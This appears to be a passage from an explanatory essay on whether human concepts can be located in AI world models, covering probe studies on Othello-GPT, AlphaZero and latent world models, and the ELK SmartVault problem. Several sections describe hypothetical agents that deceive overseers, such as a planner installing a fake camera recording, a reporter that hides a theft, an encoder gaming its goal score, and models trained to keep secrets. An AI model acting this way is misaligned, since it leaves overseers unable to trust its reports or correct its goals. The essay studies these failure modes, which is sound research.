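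The failure of the first linear probes follows from a line of algebra. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the colour of a disc is

c = m · t.

No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour even if the network represents both quantities perfectly. It can still identify empty squares. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified them all and guessed the other squares' colours at random would be right about 75 per cent of the time, which is what the linear probes scored.

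This is a small example of the ontology identification problem. Suppose designers want an agent to end up with as many black discs as possible, and they look for "black" in Othello-GPT using only positions where Black is about to move. They find a linear φ that looks almost perfect, because "mine" and "black" are the same discs in those positions. The planner then uses φ to score the positions that follow Black's moves, when White is about to move and "mine" means white. As a result, the agent will choose the moves that leave the most white discs on the board.

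The correct φ is short. It reads "mine" and "yours" and swaps them on White's turns. Designers could get it without noticing the swap, because a nonlinear probe trained on both players' turns learns the swap from the labels. So the mismatch does little harm here as long as the labelled examples cover both cases. The cases are obvious in Othello, but designers working with a model of a kitchen or a city might not know which ones to include.

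Both teams also checked that the network uses this board. Nanda and colleagues pushed its internal state in the "mine" direction for one of the opponent's discs and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On average they found 0.10 errors per position, against 2.7 without this change. But the network doesn't rely entirely on the board. From about the middle of a game onwards, it often computed the right moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board, which suggests that it has shortcuts for positions with few empty squares.

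Later work has mostly supported the main finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence that such models represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear board representation as established and uses it to check its account of individual neurons.

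### Just enough of the board

A less favourable result came from a test of how networks learn new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) assigned every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1. They retrained a network on a few labelled games and checked how it labelled the rest. If the network represents each game by the board it leads to, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to games that lead to different boards.

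A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure, where 1 is perfect, and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game improved four other types of network on the first measure, but none scored above 0.7.

Vafa and colleagues then retrained networks to output the full board. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks were grouping boards by which moves they allowed, which is all the original task required. Similarly, the value-equivalent models of the previous section keep only what the reward requires.

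These results seem to conflict with a probe that reads the board with 99.6 per cent accuracy because the two methods use different amounts of labelled data. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training samples to converge, which is enough for a probe to pick out the board from everything else in the network. With only a few samples, the outcome depends on which distinctions are easiest to build on in the network, and here those were distinctions between sets of legal moves. Designers who have only a handful of labelled diamonds face the same dependence on whichever distinctions are easiest to build on in their agent's network.

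A simpler world in the same study resembles de Blanc's corridor. An agent moves along a line of up to five places, and the network receives only its steps (left, right or stay). As the number of places grew, the networks relied less on the true place when they learned something new. All the middle places allow the same three steps, so a network that groups places by legal steps merges them. A goal of standing in the second place might then lose its meaning.

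### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then retrained it on a sample of the true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest.

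Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To see what law the network was following, researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The program found a different formula for each of four other samples, and none was close to Newton's. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a network that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

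That comparison may be slightly unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its path around a much heavier sun because the mass has very little effect on the path. But missing masses wouldn't explain why the formulas leave out distance, since the network could easily have calculated distance from the positions.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on how much of the past the network sees. In a simplified version of the experiment, a transformer that saw only the last two positions computed gravitational forces internally, while one that saw a long history fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler had done. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's current position and velocity, which can be used with Newton's laws to predict the next position. A long history also makes it possible to predict the next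 position by fitting an ellipse.

So the same data can lead to either of two ontologies, depending on a setting that engineers might choose to save memory. If a goal mentions the force on a spacecraft, the first model has a quantity that corresponds to it, but in the second, φ would have to calculate the force from the shape of the ellipse, the craft's place on it and its mass. Encouragingly, the reply shows that people can sometimes steer a model towards their own categories without writing the model by hand, but the researchers knew which categories they were looking for and could check whether the model had learned them.

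In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues found a similar gap in transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers nearly always produced legal turns, but the street map that best fit their routes included streets that don't exist. A goal of avoiding a particular street would be hard to attach to such a map.

### Agents that succeed with a poor model

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, October 2026) examined three systems that, unlike the networks above, choose actions to reach a goal. Each has an encoder and a learned world model like those of a designed agent.

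DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing its observations. LeWorldModel (LeWM) is trained without rewards or reconstruction. It learns to predict its own next latent state, and a separate planner uses it after training. The three tasks were among the simplest of their kind. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole, it does the same by pushing a cart that the pole is attached to. In Reacher, it moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target.

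Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Write r(s) for the latent state that the encoder produces when the true state is s, f(s, a) for the true state that follows action a, and f̂ for the learned prediction. The first condition is

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.

Predicting in latent space must give the same result as letting the world change and then encoding the new state. The encoder r must also map different states to different latent states, so that no information about the state is lost.

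A faithful model would make a written goal much easier to apply. If r never merges states, it has an inverse, and that inverse is a correct φ. The first condition then ensures that φ(f̂(r(s), a)) is the true next state f(s, a), so U gets the right input for every predicted outcome. Designers would still have to find φ, but they would know it exists. A goal that concerns only part of the state, such as the position of the cart, would not need a fully faithful model.

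To measure the first condition, they compute *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). Given the start of an episode and the list of actions, the model predicts H steps ahead without further observations. LRC(H) is the R² between its predicted latent states and those the encoder produces from the actual episode. A faithful model scores 100 per cent at every H, while a model that always predicts the average latent state scores 0.

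High rewards turned out to be compatible with very poor predictions. Two versions trained on CartPole images, each given a single frame plus the true velocities, show how far the two measures can come apart:

| Model | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 scored almost as high as a version that received the complete true state (878), although its predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks, which are trained directly for the task, may make up for errors in the world model. LeWM has no such networks, and even its much better predictions weren't enough to plan the whole swing.

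If TD-MPC2's success doesn't depend on accurate long predictions, it isn't evidence that a U written over those predictions would work in a designed agent.

The second condition was harder to test directly, so they trained nonlinear probes to read each physical quantity from the latent state. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, so 100 per cent means the latent state was no help. Errors were mostly between 0 and 7 per cent for positions and angles, and between 3 and 22 per cent for velocities. The velocity errors were much larger for models trained on images than for those given the true state.

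A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. When the researchers gave LeWM and TD-MPC2 one frame instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130 per cent, which was worse than the control. The error fell to between 1 and 2 per cent when they supplied the true velocities.

They conclude that none of the systems solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully. The closest was a version of LeWM that they built to take the true state as input, which an agent in the world does not get. It kept an LRC of 99.9 per cent over 30 steps in CartPole.

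Missing velocities were only part of the problem. In another CartPole experiment, LeWM received the complete state, scrambled by a fixed, reversible function of up to three layers that preserved all the information. LeWM solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. This parallels the theoretical result that independent causes are hard to recover after nonlinear mixing.

### A speed limit for the pole

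Suppose designers give the CartPole agent a rule that the pole must never turn faster than 300 degrees per second, perhaps because the joint would break. The rule is very clear as part of U, but it needs a φ that reads the pole's angular velocity from z.

Suppose the control probe misjudges velocity by 200 degrees per second on average. The range of 3 to 22 per cent then corresponds to average errors of 6 to 44 degrees per second. LeWM trained on three frames had a velocity error of about 10 per cent in CartPole, which would be 20 degrees per second. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 25 degrees per second.

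A plan that actually swings the pole at 330 degrees per second breaks the rule, but φ will estimate the speed at 300 or less about 12 per cent of the time. That error rate might be tolerable if the agent considered only one plan, but a planner considers many, and it will tend to favour fast swings because they get the pole upright sooner. If it compares 20 such plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the check is about 91 per cent.

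The designers could leave a margin by setting the written limit at 250. A plan at 330 would then pass only about 0.07 per cent of the time, and at least one of 20 such plans would pass about 1.4 per cent of the time. The agent could not use speeds between 250 and 300, which may be acceptable.

But the margin is only as good as the estimate of the error, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that errors in predicted velocity grow at the high speeds the rule is about. The planner also applies the rule to predicted states, so errors in the world model add to errors in φ. For TD-MPC2 trained on three frames, LRC had already fallen to 29.6 per cent after 10 steps. A limit on the cart's position would be much more reliable, at least for the present state, because the probes read positions well.

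The study offers some support for using φ. LeWM's usual planner compares the latent state it predicts with the latent state of the goal. The researchers also tried a planner that maximised U(φ(z)), using a trained network φ to translate each predicted latent state z into physical quantities and U to score them. This planner earned more reward. However, a simulator supplied the true state for every training example, and the version trained on CartPole images still failed the task.

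The study is small and its evaluation is demanding. The prediction tests used random actions that covered a wide range of states, including some that a well-trained controller would rarely visit. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples, not as proof that all latent world models fail this way. Larger systems may well do better, but high reward, the evidence usually offered for them, wouldn't show that they do.

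### What AlphaZero knows about chess

Human concepts sometimes appear in a network that was not trained on human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to detect a large set of human chess concepts in the network's activations. Some were simple, such as whether a player is in check, and others came from the hand-written rules of the chess engine Stockfish. Many became detectable during training. When the researchers used differences in piece counts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn for pawns, knights and queens.

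This is some of the best evidence for natural abstractions, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. But it played by the same rules as people, and those rules already divide the game into pieces and squares. A robot that learns from a camera isn't given a world already divided into objects.

Some concepts also became less readable as AlphaZero improved. After about 100,000 training steps, its later layers matched Stockfish's score for material (the total value of the pieces) less well, and its match with Stockfish's measure of threats rose and then fell. A φ fitted halfway through training would have got worse as the program improved. In chess, designers could refit it because Stockfish can label any position automatically.

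Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched for directions in its internal state that scored higher all along the line of play its search chose than along the lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that exemplified it, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27 per cent of the remainder because human games could express them as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

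They then gave puzzles based on the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the players tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, so the concepts don't seem to be beyond human understanding. But four is a small sample, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved only because the first round primed them to look for strange moves. None of the concepts has a name. The researchers describe one as improving the placement of one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but admit that this description may not capture it.

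One puzzle for that concept shows how it can conflict with a written goal. White can give up a queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and then carry on developing its pieces. This works only because White has first provoked Black into advancing a particular pawn. If a designer wrote U as "stay ahead in points", φ would be accurate, since piece counts are easy to read, but the agent would reject the move. The designer could not have made an exception for the concept without knowing it existed.

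Human and machine concepts still overlap a great deal. In Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, directions fitted to labelled human concepts classified new positions correctly 99 per cent of the time for the presence of pieces, 92 per cent for strategic themes and 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts. Concepts closer to the rules of the game carry over better.

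### Human concepts in language models

The representations in language models most closely resemble human categories, which is less surprising because these models learn from text that people wrote. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had models infer concepts from context. Their internal representations converged on a common structure that didn't depend on the particular context. That structure predicted people's judgements about the concepts and aligned with patterns of activity in human brains.

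Such a model very probably has something that corresponds to "diamond" or "person", and it would give designers a much better starting point for φ than TD-MPC2 would. The correspondence seems to be closer for some kinds of concept than for others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models agreed well with people on aspects such as emotion, but less well on how things look, feel or sound and on how the body interacts with them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study associates with GPT-4's training on images.

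Both of those models are old now, and newer ones were trained on far more images and video. But the weak spots matter for robots because many of their goals concern how things move and feel. A language model's concept of "fragile" could match people's and still be of limited help in finding the latent states in a robot's world model that represent a glass about to break.

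## Can a human concept be located inside a trained model?

To find a φ for a finished model, designers have to connect its latent states to their own knowledge of diamonds. Arbital suggests searching the model for something that fits a description of diamond, searching it for the cause of diamond pictures, or having programmers inspect it and point to the part that stands for diamond.

Either kind of search needs a model that marks its objects and causes, which a list of latent numbers does not do. Even with a readable diagram of causes, the search could return a strange answer. For example, an agent that thinks it may be in a simulation could conclude that whoever runs the simulation is the most likely cause of its pictures of diamonds.

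Inspection works for any model that people can understand, but they have to repeat it after every change. If the model updates each night and an inspection takes a week, the findings will always be out of date.

### Building a probe

In practice, researchers mostly use labelled examples. To build a probe for diamonds, they run the model on many situations in which they know whether a diamond is present, and they record the latent state z each time. They then choose a list of weights w and an offset b so that

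p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

comes out near 1 for the states with a diamond and near 0 for the others. Here w·z means multiplying each latent number by its weight and adding up the results. A planner could use p as its φ for this one property.

A good fit proves little by itself, because if z has 500 numbers, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any 501 examples, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test a probe on examples they held back, and often compare it with a control probe, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did.

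Another problem is that a probe with several layers may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the model. A probe with enough layers could identify diamonds from raw camera pixels, but that would not show that the camera has a concept of diamond. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers have proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but have not settled on one.

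Agent designers can worry less about this than people who want to know how a network works, because φ only has to give the right answers. But a flexible probe can fit the same labels in many more ways than a simple one, so the labels do less to determine its answers on unlabeled cases.

### The guarded diamond

People can't label cases where they can't tell what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made these cases a research problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's, and relates it closely to ontology identification.

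"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planner searches for an action sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video.

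A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video in which the diamond looks safe. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the replacement or tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by training a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the terms used here, the reporter computes φ and looks up the answer in the resulting human-style state.

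The obvious way to train the reporter is to use scenes that people fully understand. A weak AI can operate the vault with simple plans, people label what happened, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The hope is that it will also answer correctly about plans nobody can follow.

Two very different reporters would match those labels. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

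| What happens | Is the diamond in the vault? | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and nobody gets in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect recording and takes the diamond | No | Yes | No | Yes |
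| A lighting fault makes the pedestal look empty | Yes | No | Yes | No |

People can correctly label the first three cases, and both reporters get them right. The reporters disagree only in the last two, where the viewer is wrong. Adding more examples like the first three, however many, would not distinguish the reporters.

Adding the hard cases with viewers' labels would make the problem worse. Suppose 20 of 10,000 labelled videos contain a perfect recording, and the viewers wrongly label them "yes". The translator then disagrees with 20 labels and the simulator with none, so training favours the simulator.

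Because of this disagreement, the choice of φ can determine whether the planner protects the diamond. Suppose the best honest plan has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the diamond safe, and a plan that installs a fake recording has a 99 per cent chance of fooling a viewer. The planner picks the honest plan if φ is the translator, but installs the recording if φ is the simulator. Using the simulator repeats the problem with the percept goal, except that the planner optimises a person's beliefs instead of the camera image.

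### Better labels

People can label some scenes that would fool a viewer. A human operator could run the vault, try to trick other people, and report what happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator uses flaw 9, but the viewer thinks only of flaws 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that copies the viewer would give an answer that contradicts the operator's correct label.

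But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough viewer who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that depends on physics no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but an attack could still depend on physics people hadn't learned. Training a predictor may also find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them to people, in which case the assistants would fall behind.

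The last proposal in this series is for people to adopt the best predictive model outright and use it to label scenes. This runs into the original problem again, because the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". In that case, people using it would predict the video very well but still not know how to label the scenes.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the reporters, a regulariser might. A regulariser is a penalty added to the error during training, so that training favours the reporter with the smaller penalty when two give equally good answers. A penalty on length favours the translator only if it is shorter than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but its length stays the same however large the predictor gets. The translator only needs to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, but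 those definitions may keep getting longer as the predictor grows. If it takes a million bits to describe how people reason, the penalty helps only while the translation takes fewer than a million.

Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the predicted video last. A translator can read "the thief takes the diamond" as soon as the predictor has computed it, but a simulator needs the video to work out what a viewer would think. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads, along with its own computation.

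In their counterexample, a thief alters the camera at one o'clock so that it will always show the diamond. At two o'clock he will steal the diamond, but only if nobody can detect the alteration. Suppose a reporter answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it stayed. In the predicted events, people's belief is settled by one o'clock, so this reporter can answer "yes" then, while the translator has to follow the events until two to learn whether the diamond is stolen. The penalty therefore favours the reporter that hides the theft.

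Counterexamples like this one show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible predictor for which it fails, because they want methods that still work for systems far more capable than today's. They still think it plausible that the simple method would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. They leave open whether a penalty on computation time could work with a cleverly chosen set of training scenes.

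### Eliciting latent knowledge since 2021

*ELK prize results* describes a proposal submitted for a prize run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is to reward reporters whose answers depend on more than the video. If two worlds produce identical footage, but one has a safe diamond and the other a hacked camera, the simulator must give the same answer in both, while the translator can give different ones. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by switching between "yes" and "no" according to the temperature of the vault, which would not reveal any thefts.

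ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, keeps the diamond and the cameras but tries to avoid locating "diamond" in the predictor. Roughly, it proposes explaining how the predictor normally arrives at the prediction that a diamond will appear on camera, and flagging any case where it arrives at that prediction differently. This method would flag a recording because the image no longer depends on light from the pedestal. It might also flag a new mirror in the vault, so people would still have to decide which anomalies matter.

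Locating a human concept inside a trained model requires explanations of how large networks work, which nobody can yet produce. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano says he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems by running it, but can't predict the rate by analysing the network. ARC is betting that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training. Christiano thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. In 2021 he gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance to finding a method of eliciting latent knowledge that works in the worst case, but the two figures aren't comparable because the earlier one answered a different question and had no deadline.

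Other researchers work with language models, where experiments are easier. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that these models hold information they don't express. Burns and colleagues found internal directions related to truth in 2022 without using labels, and Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that a model's internal states can reveal whether a claim is true even when its text is misleading. These results are encouraging, but researchers can test a probe for truth only on claims whose truth they already know, and a probe for "what well-informed people believe" would score just as well on those claims.

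*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it each time how good the evaluator is, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it had in training, and there a direct translator and a simulator of a very clever person could again give different answers.

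Researchers can also plant the hidden knowledge themselves. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of October 2025*, a team from Warsaw, Oxford, Anthropic and elsewhere trained three families of language models to keep secrets, then used them to test methods of extracting those secrets. Because the team knew the secrets, it could check every answer, which the owner of the SmartVault can't do. In a 2026 post, Anthropic still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, and contrasts these with failures that public benchmarks can measure.

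### Can a safe method be automatic?

There is also an argument that no automatic method could do what the SmartVault's owner wants. It starts from two modest requirements. A reporter is *conservative* if it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It is *helpful* if it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set (the cases people can label themselves).

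Suppose some method always turns labels from an easy set into a reporter with both properties. People can trust each new "yes", so they can add those cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. The set grows each time, and if a suitable predictor always exists, the process can stop only when the set covers every case.

In one of the stranger of those cases, robotic surgery turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks perfect, but the dog can't live on ordinary food, because the food's molecules now have the wrong handedness for its body. A reporter that answers "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?" has made a serious mistake. A mirror-image diamond, though, would satisfy nearly any owner. The difference is in what people want from dogs and diamonds. The labels can't have supplied that information, because they recorded only answers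 to simple factual questions, so according to the argument, no such method exists.

Adding a little to the easy set each round may never extend it to everything. A helpful reporter may add only one case per round, and the additions may shrink. If the easy set reached 1 kilometre from the vault and successive rounds added 500 metres, 250 metres, 125 metres and so on, no number of rounds would take it past 2 kilometres. The argument also needs every round to be perfectly reliable, so a method that is very reliable but not perfect doesn't lead to the strange conclusion. If each round had a 99 per cent chance of adding no false "yes", a hundred rounds would all be safe only about 37 per cent of the time.

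A commenter replied that the reporter doesn't need to decide every case. If somebody takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter can answer "ambiguous". A planner that looks for a clear "yes" will avoid such plans and choose one that leaves the diamond where it is. Another reply was that the argument first excludes ambiguous questions and later reintroduces them. Christiano and colleagues do restrict themselves to unambiguous questions, such as whether somebody removed the diamond from the room.

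These replies seem right about the diamond, since an owner has plenty of acceptable plans that involve nothing strange. The dog is harder, because somebody who has never heard of molecular handedness would have no reason to label a mirror-image dog with perfect organs as ambiguous. A very cautious reporter could answer "ambiguous" whenever something changes that never changed in training. It would then reject the mirror-image dog, but also a dog moved to an unfamiliar room, unless somebody had told it that rooms don't matter.

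### Changing the concept inside the network

A probe shows that the latent state carries information about diamonds, but not that the model uses this information. The probe could also be detecting something other than the diamond, such as a guard who stands in the vault whenever the diamond is there. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter test. Researchers write a simple algorithm they think the network follows, change a variable in it, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether both give the same result.

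For the vault, the algorithm might be "if the diamond is present, the scales read 10 grams; otherwise they read 0". Researchers run the network on a *base* scene, with a diamond in daylight, and a *source* scene, with an empty pedestal at night. They then copy the supposed diamond variable from the source run into the base run and let the network finish. If they have the right variable, the predicted reading drops to 0 and the picture still shows daylight. If they instead copied the variable for a guard who appears only in the base scene, the guard disappears and the scales still read 10.

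Networks rarely keep a concept in a single number, so researchers first apply an alignment map M, a reversible function that rearranges the internal state h into new coordinates. The altered state is

h′ = M⁻¹(M(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from M(h_source)).

They train M to make the network agree with the algorithm, then measure the share of new pairs on which the two agree, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

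*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can match under all corresponding interventions without anybody knowing where the smaller model's variables sit in the larger one. A *constructive* abstraction also requires each of the smaller model's variables to have its own block of the larger model's variables, with no overlap. Designers need something like this for φ because they want to know which latent numbers to read.

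### A test that every network passes

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if M can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it. The test therefore barely distinguishes between such algorithms. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that every output is reachable from some internal state.

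Roughly, this is possible because the internal state identifies the input completely, so a flexible enough M can compute what the algorithm would output after any swap. M can then arrange the coordinates so that the swap produces an internal state that leads the network to give this output. All the reasoning steps are then computed in M, and the network only has to output the result.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's inner variable records the order of the two names. With a nonlinear M, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100 per cent agreement with this algorithm, so an analyst could "find" the order of the names in a network that had learned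 nothing.

The theorem proves only that a suitable map M exists, and that map could be an extreme case of overfitting. Success on new sentences shows that training can find a suitable map in practice, at least for this task. On a different task, the trained maps stayed near chance accuracy when the algorithm's inner variable was an exact copy of part of the input, probably because the maps were too small.

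Restricting M to linear functions makes the test informative again. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues used for the sentences, which has 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to full agreement only once training was complete, and their success rose with the model's accuracy. But a linear M will miss any concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that nobody has yet found a nonlinear variable that plays a causal role in a pretrained large language model. Both can be true, because a network may contain information in a nonlinear form without using it in that form.

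A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), showed that linear maps aren't safe either. It gives the hypothetical example of adding one neuron to a language model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the men are". The new neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It doesn't connect to any later part of the model, so it can't affect what the model writes.

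Call this neuron g, and let n be the direction that controls the verb, with "are" for n above 0. As an illustration, suppose n is −0.5 in sentences about one man or one woman. A linear map can replace g and n with the coordinates

u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (n − g)/√2.

Copying u from a sentence about a woman into one about a man and converting back gives n = 0.5, so the model writes "the man are". This happens because the map reads gender from a neuron that does nothing and passes the difference on to a different direction, which affects the verb. The result wrongly suggests that the model has a gender variable that controls whether the verb is plural.

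Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. The neuron is imaginary, but they also found parasite features in real models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary for a faithful feature, but not sufficient.

The necessary half may be too strict for a designed agent. A shop robot's model could record a stone's colour accurately without using it, and φ could still read the colour correctly from the current latent state. But the planner scores predicted states, and a model that doesn't use the colour to predict anything may not carry it forward into those states. The intervention test is useful here because it checks whether changing "diamond present" changes the forecast as it should.

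### When the model keeps learning

A correct φ has to remain correct after the agent learns more. There is reason to doubt that it will, since some human chess concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers as the system improved.

In Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the effect of training differed between larger and smaller models. In the 410-million-parameter model, simple maps worked better as training went on, so a concept that needed a complicated map early on could later be read with a simpler one. In the two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, the nonlinear maps agreed perfectly with the algorithm before training and less well after it, possibly because small models saturate late in training and their internal states crowd into a few directions, which makes the information harder to reach.

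These results concern whether researchers can fit a new map at each stage. An agent that carries its φ from one stage to the next also needs the old φ to keep working without new labels. If training rotates the latent state, a newly fitted probe works as well as before, but the old one can fail completely because it now reads the wrong mixture of latent variables.

Take the earlier example with one axis for diamond and one for lamplight, where an hour's work adds either one unit of diamond or three units of light. After a rotation by an angle θ, the old φ reads

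cos θ × diamond + sin θ × light.

At 10 degrees, the diamond scores 0.98 and the light 0.52, so the agent still makes diamonds. The two scores are equal at about 18.4 degrees, and beyond that the agent turns up the lamp instead. At that angle the old φ still has a correlation of 0.95 with the true amount of diamond, so it might well pass a routine accuracy check.

Designers could keep a set of labelled scenes and refit φ after every update, which would correct a rotation like this one. But the set contains only scenes that people understood when they labelled them. As the agent learns new ways to affect the world, a growing share of its plans will lead to states unlike any in the set.

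Further training of the encoder can also make φ inaccurate. If the encoder is trained only to improve predictions, this happens by accident. If it is also rewarded when U(φ(z)) is high, it can raise the score by giving ordinary states representations that φ labels "diamond", without any change in the world. Designers can avoid this by keeping the goal's score out of the encoder's training.

### Retargeting the search

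Wentworth has proposed a use for a located concept, which he calls "retargeting the search". He considers a network that developed its own goals in training, and assumes it contains a general search process and an internal concept close to what people want. The search process takes a goal in the network's internal terms and returns a plan. Researchers who could read the network well enough would find where the search process stores its goal and replace that goal with the human concept. They wouldn't have to build a planner or train the goal into the network.

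Replacing a trained network's goal with a human concept assumes that the network searches for ways to reach a goal and that it contains a matching concept. Both assumptions could fail. A network may act on a large collection of habits without any general search, in which case it has no goal to replace. TD-MPC2 seems closer to this case, since it balanced its pole while its long-range predictions were nearly useless. The hope for a matching concept rests on natural abstractions, the idea that different learners tend to form the same concepts. That hope is more reasonable for "diamond" than for "a friend's real happiness".

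When people write an agent's planner themselves, they know where the goal goes, so they don't have to find a search process or check that they found the right one. They still have to find the concept, and the planner will exploit any mistake in it. If they insert a parasite feature that reads diamonds from one direction and steers the forecast through another, the planner can raise the score along the second direction alone.

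They also have to apply the concept to the model's predicted state of the table. If they apply it to the predicted camera image, the agent will again put a photograph in front of the lens. Even when they apply it to the predicted state, the concept must refer to the diamond itself, not to what a viewer would believe about it. The labels that people can supply fit both meanings.

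## Does a hard-wired cost over a learned model avoid the problem?

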